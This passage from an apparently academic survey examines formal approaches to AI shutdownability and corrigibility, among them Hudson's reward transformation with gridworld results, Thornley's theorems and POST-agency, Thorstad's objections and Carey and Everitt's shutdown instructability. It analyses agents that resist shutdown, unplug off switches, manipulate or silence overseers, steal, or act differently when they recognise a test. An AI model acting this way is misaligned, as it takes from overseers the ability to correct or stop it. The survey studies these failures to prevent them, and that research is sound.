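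His case for obedient subagents depends partly on his expectation that advanced agents will usually want subagents they can stop. In one of his examples, his reward functions don't help. R_S penalises complete petrol cars, so it gives the agent no reason to build an off switch into a subagent that makes only petrol engines.

A critic could accept every theorem and still doubt that the agent is corrigible in the ordinary sense. The theorems prove that two agents take the same actions, so if the base agent deceives people for reasons unrelated to the button, the corrected agent will too. Holtman largely concedes this. The second version of his paper cites a case from his later work in which an agent that provably meets all six desiderata may still do some "lobbying for other reasons".

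Holtman replies that corrigibility is one layer of safety among several, so designers still need to write the safest R_N they can. He adds that no agent can be corrigible in every possible universe, so any proof needs assumptions about the world. This is a fair defence of the theorems, but it doesn't support his larger claim that the paper "closes the major open points". In 2025, Hudson thought that researchers had made little progress since 2015 on goals that are both useful and corrigible. However, Hudson doesn't discuss Holtman's design, so his view conflicts with Holtman's claim but doesn't refute it.

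### Paying for the prediction

Hudson starts from a definition of a corrigible goal, where a goal is a reward function together with a discount factor. The state of the world includes the agent's current goal, and an update is "proper" if it comes through a channel that the designers have specified. Now choose any set of states and imagine that, in those states, a proper signal leaves the goal as it was. The goal is corrigible if this never changes which actions are best:

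best actions under P = best actions under P_C, in every state and for every choice of C

Here P is the real rule for how actions change the world, C is the chosen set of states, and P_C is the altered rule. An agent that accepts a loss to unplug its off switch fails the test, because it would have no reason to do so if the signal couldn't change its goal. An agent that takes extra steps to receive an update fails too.

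Hudson's transformation turns an ordinary goal into one that passes. Every action has two parts, a base action a (what the agent does in the world) and a choice to accept or reject any update that arrives. The method then works as follows:

1. Predict Q(s, a, reject), the total discounted reward by the original goal if the agent takes a, rejects any update at no cost, and goes on pursuing that goal.
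2. Pay the agent this predicted amount for taking a, whether it accepts or rejects.
3. Add a small bonus, δ, if it accepts.
4. Set the discount factor to 0, so that the agent cares about nothing beyond this payment.

For example, suppose finishing a job is worth 10, a person will try to stop the agent, and unplugging the off switch loses 1. Let δ be 0.5.

| Action | Value by the original goal | Reward by the transformed goal |
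|---|---|---|
| Work, reject | 10 | 10 |
| Work, accept | 0 | 10.5 |
| Unplug, reject | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug, accept | 9 | 9.5 |

The transformed agent works and accepts signals. The right-hand column wouldn't change if signals stopped changing the goal, because the prediction is already based on the assumption that the agent rejects them. The transformed goal therefore meets the definition.

The incentive to accept doesn't depend on accurate predictions. If the agent's estimate for working is 14 instead of 10, it gets 14 for rejecting and 14.5 for accepting. Errors in the estimates can still do harm if they differ between base actions, for example by making unplugging look better than working.

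The agent can also receive its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out. Any change the action then makes to the agent's beliefs or goal comes too late to raise the reward. This timing removes the incentive that Armstrong's formula gave the agent to corrupt its own estimates.

Hudson's phrase "without sacrificing performance" covers only reward under the original goal, up to the first proper signal. Until then, the transformed agent takes the same base actions as the base agent and expects the same reward. The theorem also requires a goal that doesn't value avoiding updates for its own sake, in addition to the earlier conditions about ties and how the world responds to an action.

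The base agent in this comparison can reject updates without losing anything. If it couldn't, it would unplug the switch and get 9 while the transformed agent got 10. Hudson counts avoiding such losses as a possible bonus of his method.

The method requires designers to give the agent a real way to refuse them, then rely on it choosing not to use it. The agent has to actually refuse sometimes during training, because if it always accepts, it stops gathering evidence about what happens when it rejects an update. Hudson suggests having the system reject updates with a small probability. Interfering with the signal also has to lower the agent's utility. Otherwise, unplugging the switch would have the same value in the table as working.

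### Two tests in small worlds

Hudson trained small neural networks in two gridworlds, simple environments made of squares. In one, the agent earned a reward of 32 for reaching a goal square but had to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down. One tile sent a proper signal, which the agent could reject, and the other an improper signal, which it couldn't. A button could disable each tile. Hudson wanted the agent to disable the improper tile and accept the proper shutdown.

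He compared the transformed goal (δ = 8) with four alternatives: ordinary training, a bonus of 2 for accepting a shutdown, a bonus of 128 for accepting it, and an agent that had no option to reject it. Each figure is a percentage of 64 training runs.

| Training | Accepted shutdown, both tiles active | Accepted shutdown, only the proper tile active | Reached the goal, only the improper tile active |
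|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed goal | 89.06 | 92.19 | 100.00 |
| Ordinary | 6.25 | 7.81 | 98.44 |
| Bonus of 2 | 6.25 | 7.81 | 96.88 |
| Bonus of 128 | 9.38 | 9.38 | 98.44 |
| No option to reject | 0.00 | 1.56 | 62.50 |

Since the proper tile sent a signal only 90% of the time, the transformed agents accepted nearly every signal. The agents that couldn't reject a shutdown learned to prevent it. With only the proper tile active, they pressed the button to disable the tile in 79.69% of runs. Hard-coding obedience to the signal therefore gives the agent a reason to stop it from being sent.

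The other figures are weaker evidence about incentives. A bonus of 128 is four times the reward for reaching the goal, so a fully trained agent would have accepted the shutdown to get it, yet these agents did so less than 10% of the time. Hudson had first trained every agent on 512 episodes in which it always rejected shutdown, and the 1,024 episodes of main training that followed were probably too few to undo this habit. The transformed agents had an advantage because they earned their bonus for every accepting action, even when no signal came.

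In the other gridworld, the agent earned 1 for each piece of fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit was supervised, and picking a supervised piece had a 90% chance of sending the agent an update. If the agent accepted, a different policy, trained to pick ripe fruit and avoid unripe fruit, took over. Hudson wanted the agent to pick fruit without regard to supervision and to accept any update. He trained each kind of agent 32 times and tested it in 1,024 random layouts, for 32 steps each.

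| Training | Accepted the update, fruit on 60% of squares | Fruit on 40% | Fruit on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed goal | 97.67% | 98.19% | 94.96% |
| Ordinary | 5.13% | 5.01% | 5.14% |
| Bonus of 1 | 5.11% | 5.15% | 5.10% |
| Bonus of 64 | 96.41% | 88.01% | 74.41% |
| No option to reject | 29.98% | 47.86% | 64.50% |

The large bonus did almost as well as the transformation where fruit was plentiful, but it did worse as fruit became scarce. Hudson suspects the agents then received the bonus too rarely to learn from it. Agents with no option to reject avoided the signal again. In the richest layouts, they picked an average of 0.33 pieces of supervised fruit and 5.15 pieces of unsupervised unripe fruit, whereas ordinary agents picked nearly 8 of each.

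Hudson measured the match by comparing each agent's choices with those of a policy trained without any update signals. The transformed agents' choices were the closest to that policy's. The worlds are tiny and their designers decided in advance which signals were proper, but the second experiment does test whether agents behave normally right up to the update, as the theorem guarantees.

### Three aims of indifference

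Armstrong and O'Rourke sort indifference methods by three aims. Two are effective disbelief and seamless transition, described earlier. The third is an event-dependent reward, which depends on an event such as a button press without giving the agent a reason to influence that event.

Safe interruptibility is mainly a case of effective disbelief, because in the long run the learner acts as if nobody will interrupt it again. Armstrong and O'Rourke also treat the correction for Sarsa as a seamless transition in which the policy changes but the reward stays the same.

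Holtman's correction has almost the same form as their general recipe for a seamless transition. When the reward function changes from R to R′, the agent gets the future R it could have earned minus the future R′ it now expects. Their recipe fixes the time of the change in advance, but Holtman's agent can influence when the press comes, so his construction also has to provide an event-dependent reward.

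Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that an agent could delete their correction without gaining or losing any expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full R′, which would make the correction more stable.

Hudson's prediction resembles effective disbelief, because it is made on the assumption that updates never take effect. But this assumption is part of the reward, so the agent can still know that an update is coming. The agent needs no compensation for the update, because its discount factor is 0 and it therefore places no value on future reward.

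Armstrong and O'Rourke describe another way to get an event-dependent reward, not used in these constructions, which is to make the reward depend on what would have happened if the agent had followed some default policy. A shutdown version might reward the agent for stopping if people *would* have pressed the button had it stood idle all day. The agent can't avoid this by persuading people not to press the button, because nothing it does changes what would have happened. But pressing the real button wouldn't stop the agent, and Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against the method when people want actual control over the agent.

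## Does corrigibility need a match with a base agent at all?

Safe interruptibility, Holtman's correction and Hudson's transformation each require some kind of match with a base agent. But people want a shutdown button because they distrust U_N, so they have limited reason to insist on a faithful copy of the agent that maximises it. Several researchers ask only for competent work, or judge the agent by its effect on the people in charge, and one proposal removes the ordinary goal.

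### Three theorems without a base agent

Thornley asks that an agent "otherwise pursue goals competently". This requirement is weaker than either reading of the last desideratum, because the goals needn't be U_N and the agent needn't find the best way to pursue them. The problem still isn't easy, though. Thornley proved three theorems about agents that might interfere with their buttons, and none of them involves a base agent.

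The theorems are about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible futures with a probability for each. In the First Theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the chance of a press. If it prefers its prospects without a press, it will reliably try to prevent one. If it prefers its prospects after a press, it will reliably try to cause one. The theorem has six conditions:

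- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Backward Induction: it predicts its next choice and takes the prediction into account now.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: it doesn't mind interfering with the button as such, only what follows.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't care about moving probability from one to the other.
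- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Better Chances: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X instead of Y.

The earlier count of ties between short and long working lives relies on the Second Theorem, which requires Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If an agent that meets these conditions has no preference between X and Y, it will prefer even a slightly improved version of X to Y, and will prefer Y to even a slightly worsened version of X.

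The Third Theorem shows that patient agents will give something up to influence the button. It keeps the Second Theorem's conditions and adds Pareto Indifference, which says that the agent cares only about its utility at each step and when a press comes. Let L be a long life and S the same life cut short by a press. The agent is patient if it would give up some utility before the press for a larger gain afterwards (call this life L⁺), but wouldn't take the same amount extra at the start in exchange for a larger loss later (L⁻). The proof is short:

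1. Patience means that the agent prefers L⁺ to L, and L to L⁻.
2. By Completeness, it likes L at least as much as S, or S at least as much as L.
3. If it likes L at least as much, it prefers L⁺ to S, so it will give up early utility to avoid the press.
4. If it likes S at least as much, it prefers S to L⁻, so it will forgo early utility to get the press.

For example, suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and values a step without discoveries the same as a step spent switched off. It will then give up all 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown at the second. More patient agents will give up more, and Thornley expects patience to make agents more useful.

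All three theorems still apply if a designer asks only for competence, since a competent agent has to tell better results from worse ones and look ahead. An exact copy of an expected-utility maximiser satisfies Completeness, because its choices reveal complete preferences. Thornley points out that Armstrong's indifferent agents avoid the theorems' conclusions by violating Option Set Independence instead, because their correction varies with the situation. A designer who asks only for competence can also give up Completeness. The First Theorem still holds for the resulting agent, but has no consequences where the agent has no preference about a button press.

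Thornley considers two other approaches. One is to train the agent to dislike interfering with its button, but the aversion might cover only the kinds of interference that came up in training, or an unusually large reward might outweigh it. The other is to make the agent impatient, which he expects to make it less useful. Hudson's transformed agent is a partial exception, because it cares only about immediate reward, but that reward comes from a long-term forecast.

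### Preferences only between lives of equal length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving up Completeness. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many lives of the same length, but none between those of different lengths. Under Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

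Such an agent may choose at random between a short life with 5 paperclips and a long life with 6, and still choose at random if the long life has a million. No utility function can represent this, because the short life would need the same utility as both long lives, yet the agent prefers the long life with a million paperclips to the one with 6. Thornley compares the agent to a person who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always prefers mint with chips to plain mint.

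If this applied directly to shutdown, the agent would toss a coin to decide whether to resist. Thornley replies that a capable agent in the real world is never certain when it will stop. Both resisting and allowing shutdown leave some chance of each length, and a POST agent can have preferences between lotteries that cover the same lengths. Those preferences come from a further argument:

1. An agent with no preference between some outcomes shouldn't pay to change their odds. If it doesn't care which of two identical cups of coffee it gets, it won't bribe the barista to hand over the one on the right.
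2. A POST agent has no preference between lengths, so it won't pay to make one length more likely. Thornley calls this Neutrality.
3. Resisting shutdown nearly always uses up time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal.
4. The agent therefore doesn't resist.

A critic noted that if capable agents only face lotteries covering the same lengths, then every capable agent trivially has preferences only between such lotteries. This is true of the agent's choices after training, so the proposal relies on step 1. The agent has to learn an attitude from artificial choices between definite lengths, then apply it when it can only change the odds of each length.

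Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, trained simple agents in gridworlds with a reward designed to produce this attitude. The agents learned to pursue their goal well at each trajectory length while choosing between lengths at random. This is early evidence that agents can be trained to satisfy POST, but the experiments didn't test whether a capable agent would extend the attitude to uncertain choices.

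### Neutrality+ with two lengths

Neutrality settles a choice only if one action is at least as good at every length and better at one. It doesn't tell an agent whether to accept less money now for more later, because the investment loses if shutdown comes early. Thornley adds conditions about consistency and about how utilities at different lengths compare, and derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+. Let u_l(a) be the expected utility of action a if the agent's life has length l, and p(l; a) the probability of that length. The two rules are:

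Ordinary maximisation: Σ p(l; a) × u_l(a), summed over all lengths l.

Neutrality+: Σ w_l × u_l(a), summed over all lengths l.

The weights w_l stay the same whatever the agent does. Thornley's formula has no separate weights, but designers get the same effect by choosing the scale of utility at each length. The table uses Thornley's examples with a weight of one half for each length. Utility is measured in paperclips when the agent allows or resists shutdown, and in dollars in the user's account otherwise.

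| Action | Utility if short | Utility if long | Chance of long | Expected utility | Neutrality+ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Take money now | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Invest | 0 | 3 | 0.99 | 2.97 | 1.5 |
| Work | 1 | 101 | 0.99 | 100 | 51 |
| Steal | 2 | 102 | 0.01 | 3 | 52 |

An agent that only maximises U_N resists shutdown, because resisting makes the long life likely. The neutral agent ignores that advantage and allows shutdown. Both agents invest, but only the neutral agent steals, because stealing earns an extra dollar whether its life is long or short, and it ignores the fact that stealing almost guarantees an early shutdown.

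Neutrality+ also works well for the earlier project that loses 4 units at the start and gains 10 on completion. A copy of the base agent started it, and a maximiser blocked the button. Suppose blocking leaves at least a small chance of a press, and the designer sets the weights to 0.7 for an early stop and 0.3 for finishing. Declining scores 0, starting scores 0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × 6 = −1, and blocking first scores 0.7 × (−5) + 0.3 × 5 = −2. The neutral agent therefore declines the project and does not block the button. Thornley counts this as an advantage over Armstrong's and Holtman's agents, which would start work however likely they were to be stopped.

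The demand doesn't mention a base agent, but a neutral agent resembles one, because it behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will stop. It can still have accurate beliefs about its influence, because its preferences make that influence irrelevant. In effect, Thornley derives a fifth rule for the first action. The agent predicts a shutdown, as it does under the foresight rule, but treats the odds as fixed.

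### What the neutral agent still gets wrong

Thornley accepts that the stealing agent is reckless, but replies that people can still shut it down, retrain it to dislike theft and try again. If retraining lowers the utility of stealing by 2, the agent works instead. This is a good answer for mistakes that people can survive and notice, but shutting an agent down doesn't undo what it has already done. A neutral agent might take an irreversible risk for a small gain if the only other effect on its prospects was that people would stop it straight afterwards.

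The agent can also manage the news. If being stopped before the coin pays out and still running have equal weights in the earlier coin example, working scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Blocking scores 1.5 and the bad bet scores 0.5, so the agent avoids both, but it builds the arm. Building the arm scores 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 9 = 4, because the coin then always lands heads in the cases where the agent keeps running.

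Thornley expects this to cause little trouble in practice. An agent can manage the news only by committing itself, or a machine it controls, before the news arrives, and this uses resources. In his example, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown if a coin lands heads. It builds the robot if doing so is free, but not if it loses $1. The size of the loss matters, though, since the agent in the coin example builds the arm even though that also lowers utility by 1. Thornley adds that a neutral agent would commit itself in the way that uses the fewest resources, which is likely to be obvious and something people could stop.

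A related problem arises if the agent treats surviving an attempt to resist as evidence of its own power. Suppose it then expects 10 paperclips from a long life after resisting, instead of 2. Resisting scores 5 and allowing shutdown still scores 2, so it resists. Thornley replies that surviving after barely resisting would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would barely resist. In his example, this raises its chance of a long life only from 0.1 to 0.1001. That is somewhat reassuring, provided that resisting with little effort doesn't work.

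The impossibility proof about betting also applies here, because Neutrality is the same as weak indifference when the only two lengths correspond to a press and no press. A neutral agent with consistent preferences must therefore sometimes make a bad pure bet. In the example where the agent alarmed or reassured its programmers, with equal weights, the two actions with an expected U_N of 0.1 each score 0.5, while the two with an expected U_N of 0.8 each score only 0.4.

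Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful, and calls the loss a safety tax. He describes a gridworld where an agent can extend its life by moving onto a button and then collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to extend its life, while a neutral one does so only some of the time. The loss grows without limit as the designer adds coins that the agent can collect only by extending its life. He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail.

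Thornley replies to similar cases that this reasoning fails only for someone who prefers staying out of jail to going in. A POST agent has no such preference about trajectory length. This answers the objection that the agent is inconsistent, but not the objection that it loses coins. Some of this loss is deliberate, because designers are worried about agents that delay shutdown to collect coins. Thornley also limits the loss by defining shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal. A neutral robot will then wait for traffic before crossing a road, because being hit by a car would lower its utility without changing when the signal arrives.

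### A request as a reason to stop

Thorstad's own version of the problem is more limited. He wants an agent that shuts down when asked in certain circumstances, doesn't try to prevent requests in those circumstances, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. For arguments about existential risk, the circumstances that matter are those where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Whether it would also shut down during a harmless task, such as maths homework, is a separate question.

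He illustrates the main argument with his dog, which prefers to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The dog has an unconditional preference for eating and a conditional preference for dropping the item after a command. Thorstad argues that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. If a person makes a request first, two things can change:

- The agent learns from the request, as in Thorstad's earlier argument about catastrophe, and may now prefer to stop.
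- The agent's possible futures include the request. An agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it interferes with the button after a request, which violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

Suppose an agent scores carrying on at 10 if it causes no catastrophe and −500 if it does, and scores stopping at 0. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1%, carrying on is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9. If a request raises the agent's estimate of that chance to 10%, carrying on is worth 9 − 50 = −41, and the agent prefers to stop.

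The First Theorem then implies that the agent will try to get the shutdown button pressed. This is a failure on Thornley's definition, but Thorstad has dropped the ban on causing shutdown, so in these circumstances it is what he wants. The Second and Third Theorems also still hold, but their conclusion is less alarming. They show that a useful agent will often have preferences about when it stops, and Thorstad wants an agent with the right preferences in dangerous situations.

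He also disputes an older result. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider an agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or move to states that it never met in training. Some of these states are recurrent, so the agent can keep returning to them. Suppose a reward function makes shutting down the best choice. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and a recurrent state gives another function that makes shutdown a bad choice, because the agent can collect the higher reward repeatedly. Both functions fit the training data equally well. If each such function is equally likely and there are nine recurrent states, the agent has at most a one in ten chance of favouring shutdown.

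Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal will probably leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one. He argues that present systems also generalise from what they have learned, so training constrains what they do in new situations. This is a strong objection to treating the one in ten as a forecast, but it doesn't show which lesson about shutdown a system will learn.

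The best reply to Thorstad's account of requests is that the agent in the three-step model acts before anybody presses the button, so it can prevent a request before it has learned anything from one. Whether it wants to depends on its goals, which designers are unsure about. If the agent in the example scored a catastrophe at 0 instead of −500, carrying on after the request would still be worth 9, so the agent would have a reason to silence its programmers beforehand. A designer choosing precautions needs to show that a particular agent cares enough about people, whereas Thorstad says that defenders of the older arguments need to show why agents would care so little.

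### Judging an agent by human control

Carey and Everitt judge an agent by what happens to people, not by whether it matches a base agent. W is the human's own utility, with 0 as a neutral level. As before, an agent is "shutdown instructable" if it obeys shutdown requests, keeps the human vigilant and is cautious, meaning that the expected W of shutting down is at least 0. The agent must obey with probability 1 even if something forced the human's instruction to be "shut down".

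The caution condition stops an agent from making itself indispensable. Without this condition, an agent could arrange for a disaster to follow its shutdown, which would give even a vigilant human a reason to keep it running.

Together, the conditions guarantee that the agent does no harm on average. When stopping is better, the vigilant human asks for it and the agent obeys. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. The expected W is therefore no lower than if the agent always shut down, which is at least 0 by caution. For example, suppose stopping is always worth 1, and carrying on is equally likely to be worth 6 or −20. If the human can tell which case it is, the agent's expected value is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. An agent that ignored the human and always carried on would average −7.

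This result doesn't depend on U_N. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot trained to keep a person talking for as long as possible. It can manipulate the person into staying, or open a new window when they ask it to stop. A policy that does neither passes the test, even though it scores worse on the chatbot's objective.

Their definition concerns behaviour and its consequences, whereas the 2015 desiderata concern incentives, so testers don't need to see the agent's internal workings or assume that it maximises anything. But the property depends on the human as well as the agent. The same policy may pass with an attentive supervisor and fail with a tired one, even though it would match a base agent equally well in both cases.

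The test also permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the good outweighs the harm, a vigilant human has no reason to shut it down. Soares and colleagues would still count this as a failure, because they ban manipulation itself.

Constant supervision may be impractical, so Carey and Everitt also define "shutdown alignment", which means that an agent stops whenever stopping is better for the human, with or without an instruction. Shutdown alignment doesn't ensure human control. Under one policy in their example, a chatbot manipulates the person and then does the opposite of what they ask, yet still shuts down when it should because it can infer what the person really values.

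### Correctability as the only goal

A proposal from 2024 makes being correctable the agent's only goal. The agent should help its principal, the person it serves, find and fix flaws in the agent's structure, thoughts and actions, and in the consequences of those actions. The principal must be able to do this freely, so an agent that secretly controls the principal's judgement fails even if it obeys every instruction. The agent should also keep behaving this way when damaged, or stop and report the problem.

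The best argument for an agent that only wants to be correctable is that it has no separate goal for a shutdown to interrupt. In the 2015 model, U_N would be constant for such an agent, so every policy would maximise U_N equally well and the maximisation reading would place no constraint on what the agent does.

The proposal's author doesn't think a precise formula is the right training target yet, because it could capture the wrong thing and distract researchers from a better concept. The definition leaves open what counts as a flaw, who the principal is and which events are consequences of an action. These gaps matter because an agent with a single goal will pursue whatever version of that goal it has learned. For instance, if it overvalues the principal's ability to inspect it, it might keep interrupting them with requests for inspection. It might also spend resources on staying correctable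 long after the extra benefit has become tiny, as Soares and colleagues warned.

The definition also doesn't directly require the agent to do any work. If the principal asked for a house, an agent that ignored the request might count as flawed, but then most of the agent's usefulness would depend on how broadly it understands "flaw".

### Usefulness, caution and incompetence

A base agent gives designers something to compare their agent with, and safety conditions alone don't replace it. An agent that always shuts down immediately can pass Carey and Everitt's test, as long as shutting down is harmless. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that receives negative rewards in every state except shutdown, where it receives zero. The agent goes directly to shutdown, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

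One alternative to matching a base agent is to ask how well an agent serves people. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a game in which the agent tries to satisfy a human's preferences. Each act combines a shutdown instruction with an ordinary choice. The paper requires that preferences about ordinary choices and preferences about shutdown don't depend on each other. This is reasonable for many tasks, but harder to apply to the crane software. The quick program is the best if nobody presses the button and the worst if somebody does, so people can't rank the programs without considering a shutdown.

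Thornley and his colleagues measure usefulness separately for each length of life. Thorstad gives the formula for agents that collect coins:

Usefulness is the sum, over all lengths l, of p(l) × (average coins at length l ÷ the highest average any policy achieves at length l).

Suppose an agent can collect at most 2 coins in a short life and 10 in a long one. If it chooses between the lengths with equal probability and collects every coin it can, it averages 6 coins and its usefulness is 1. An agent that always takes the long life and collects all 10 coins also has a usefulness of 1. The measure therefore penalises an agent for missing coins it could have collected, but not for accepting a shorter life. Calculating it doesn't require an original agent, but it does require the best possible policy at each length as a reference, which researchers can calculate in a gridworld but not for an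 agent running a construction site.

Without a reference for comparison, caution is hard to distinguish from incompetence. Suppose a crane agent achieves 7 units of U_N. It may have spent time making the machinery safe to stop, or it may be bad at construction. If the base agent achieves 10 in the same conditions, designers know that the original system could do better, and can ask whether the crane agent lost the other 3 units by making the machinery safer. They also have to check how well the machinery stops, because a faulty modification could lower the score without making anything safer.

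They could test the agent without using the base agent, by giving it the same job on an empty site where a sudden stop would endanger nobody. A cautious agent should drop its precautions there and score close to 10, while an incompetent one would still score about 7. The agent's own performance on the empty site would replace the base agent's. However, a capable agent might recognise the test and behave differently.
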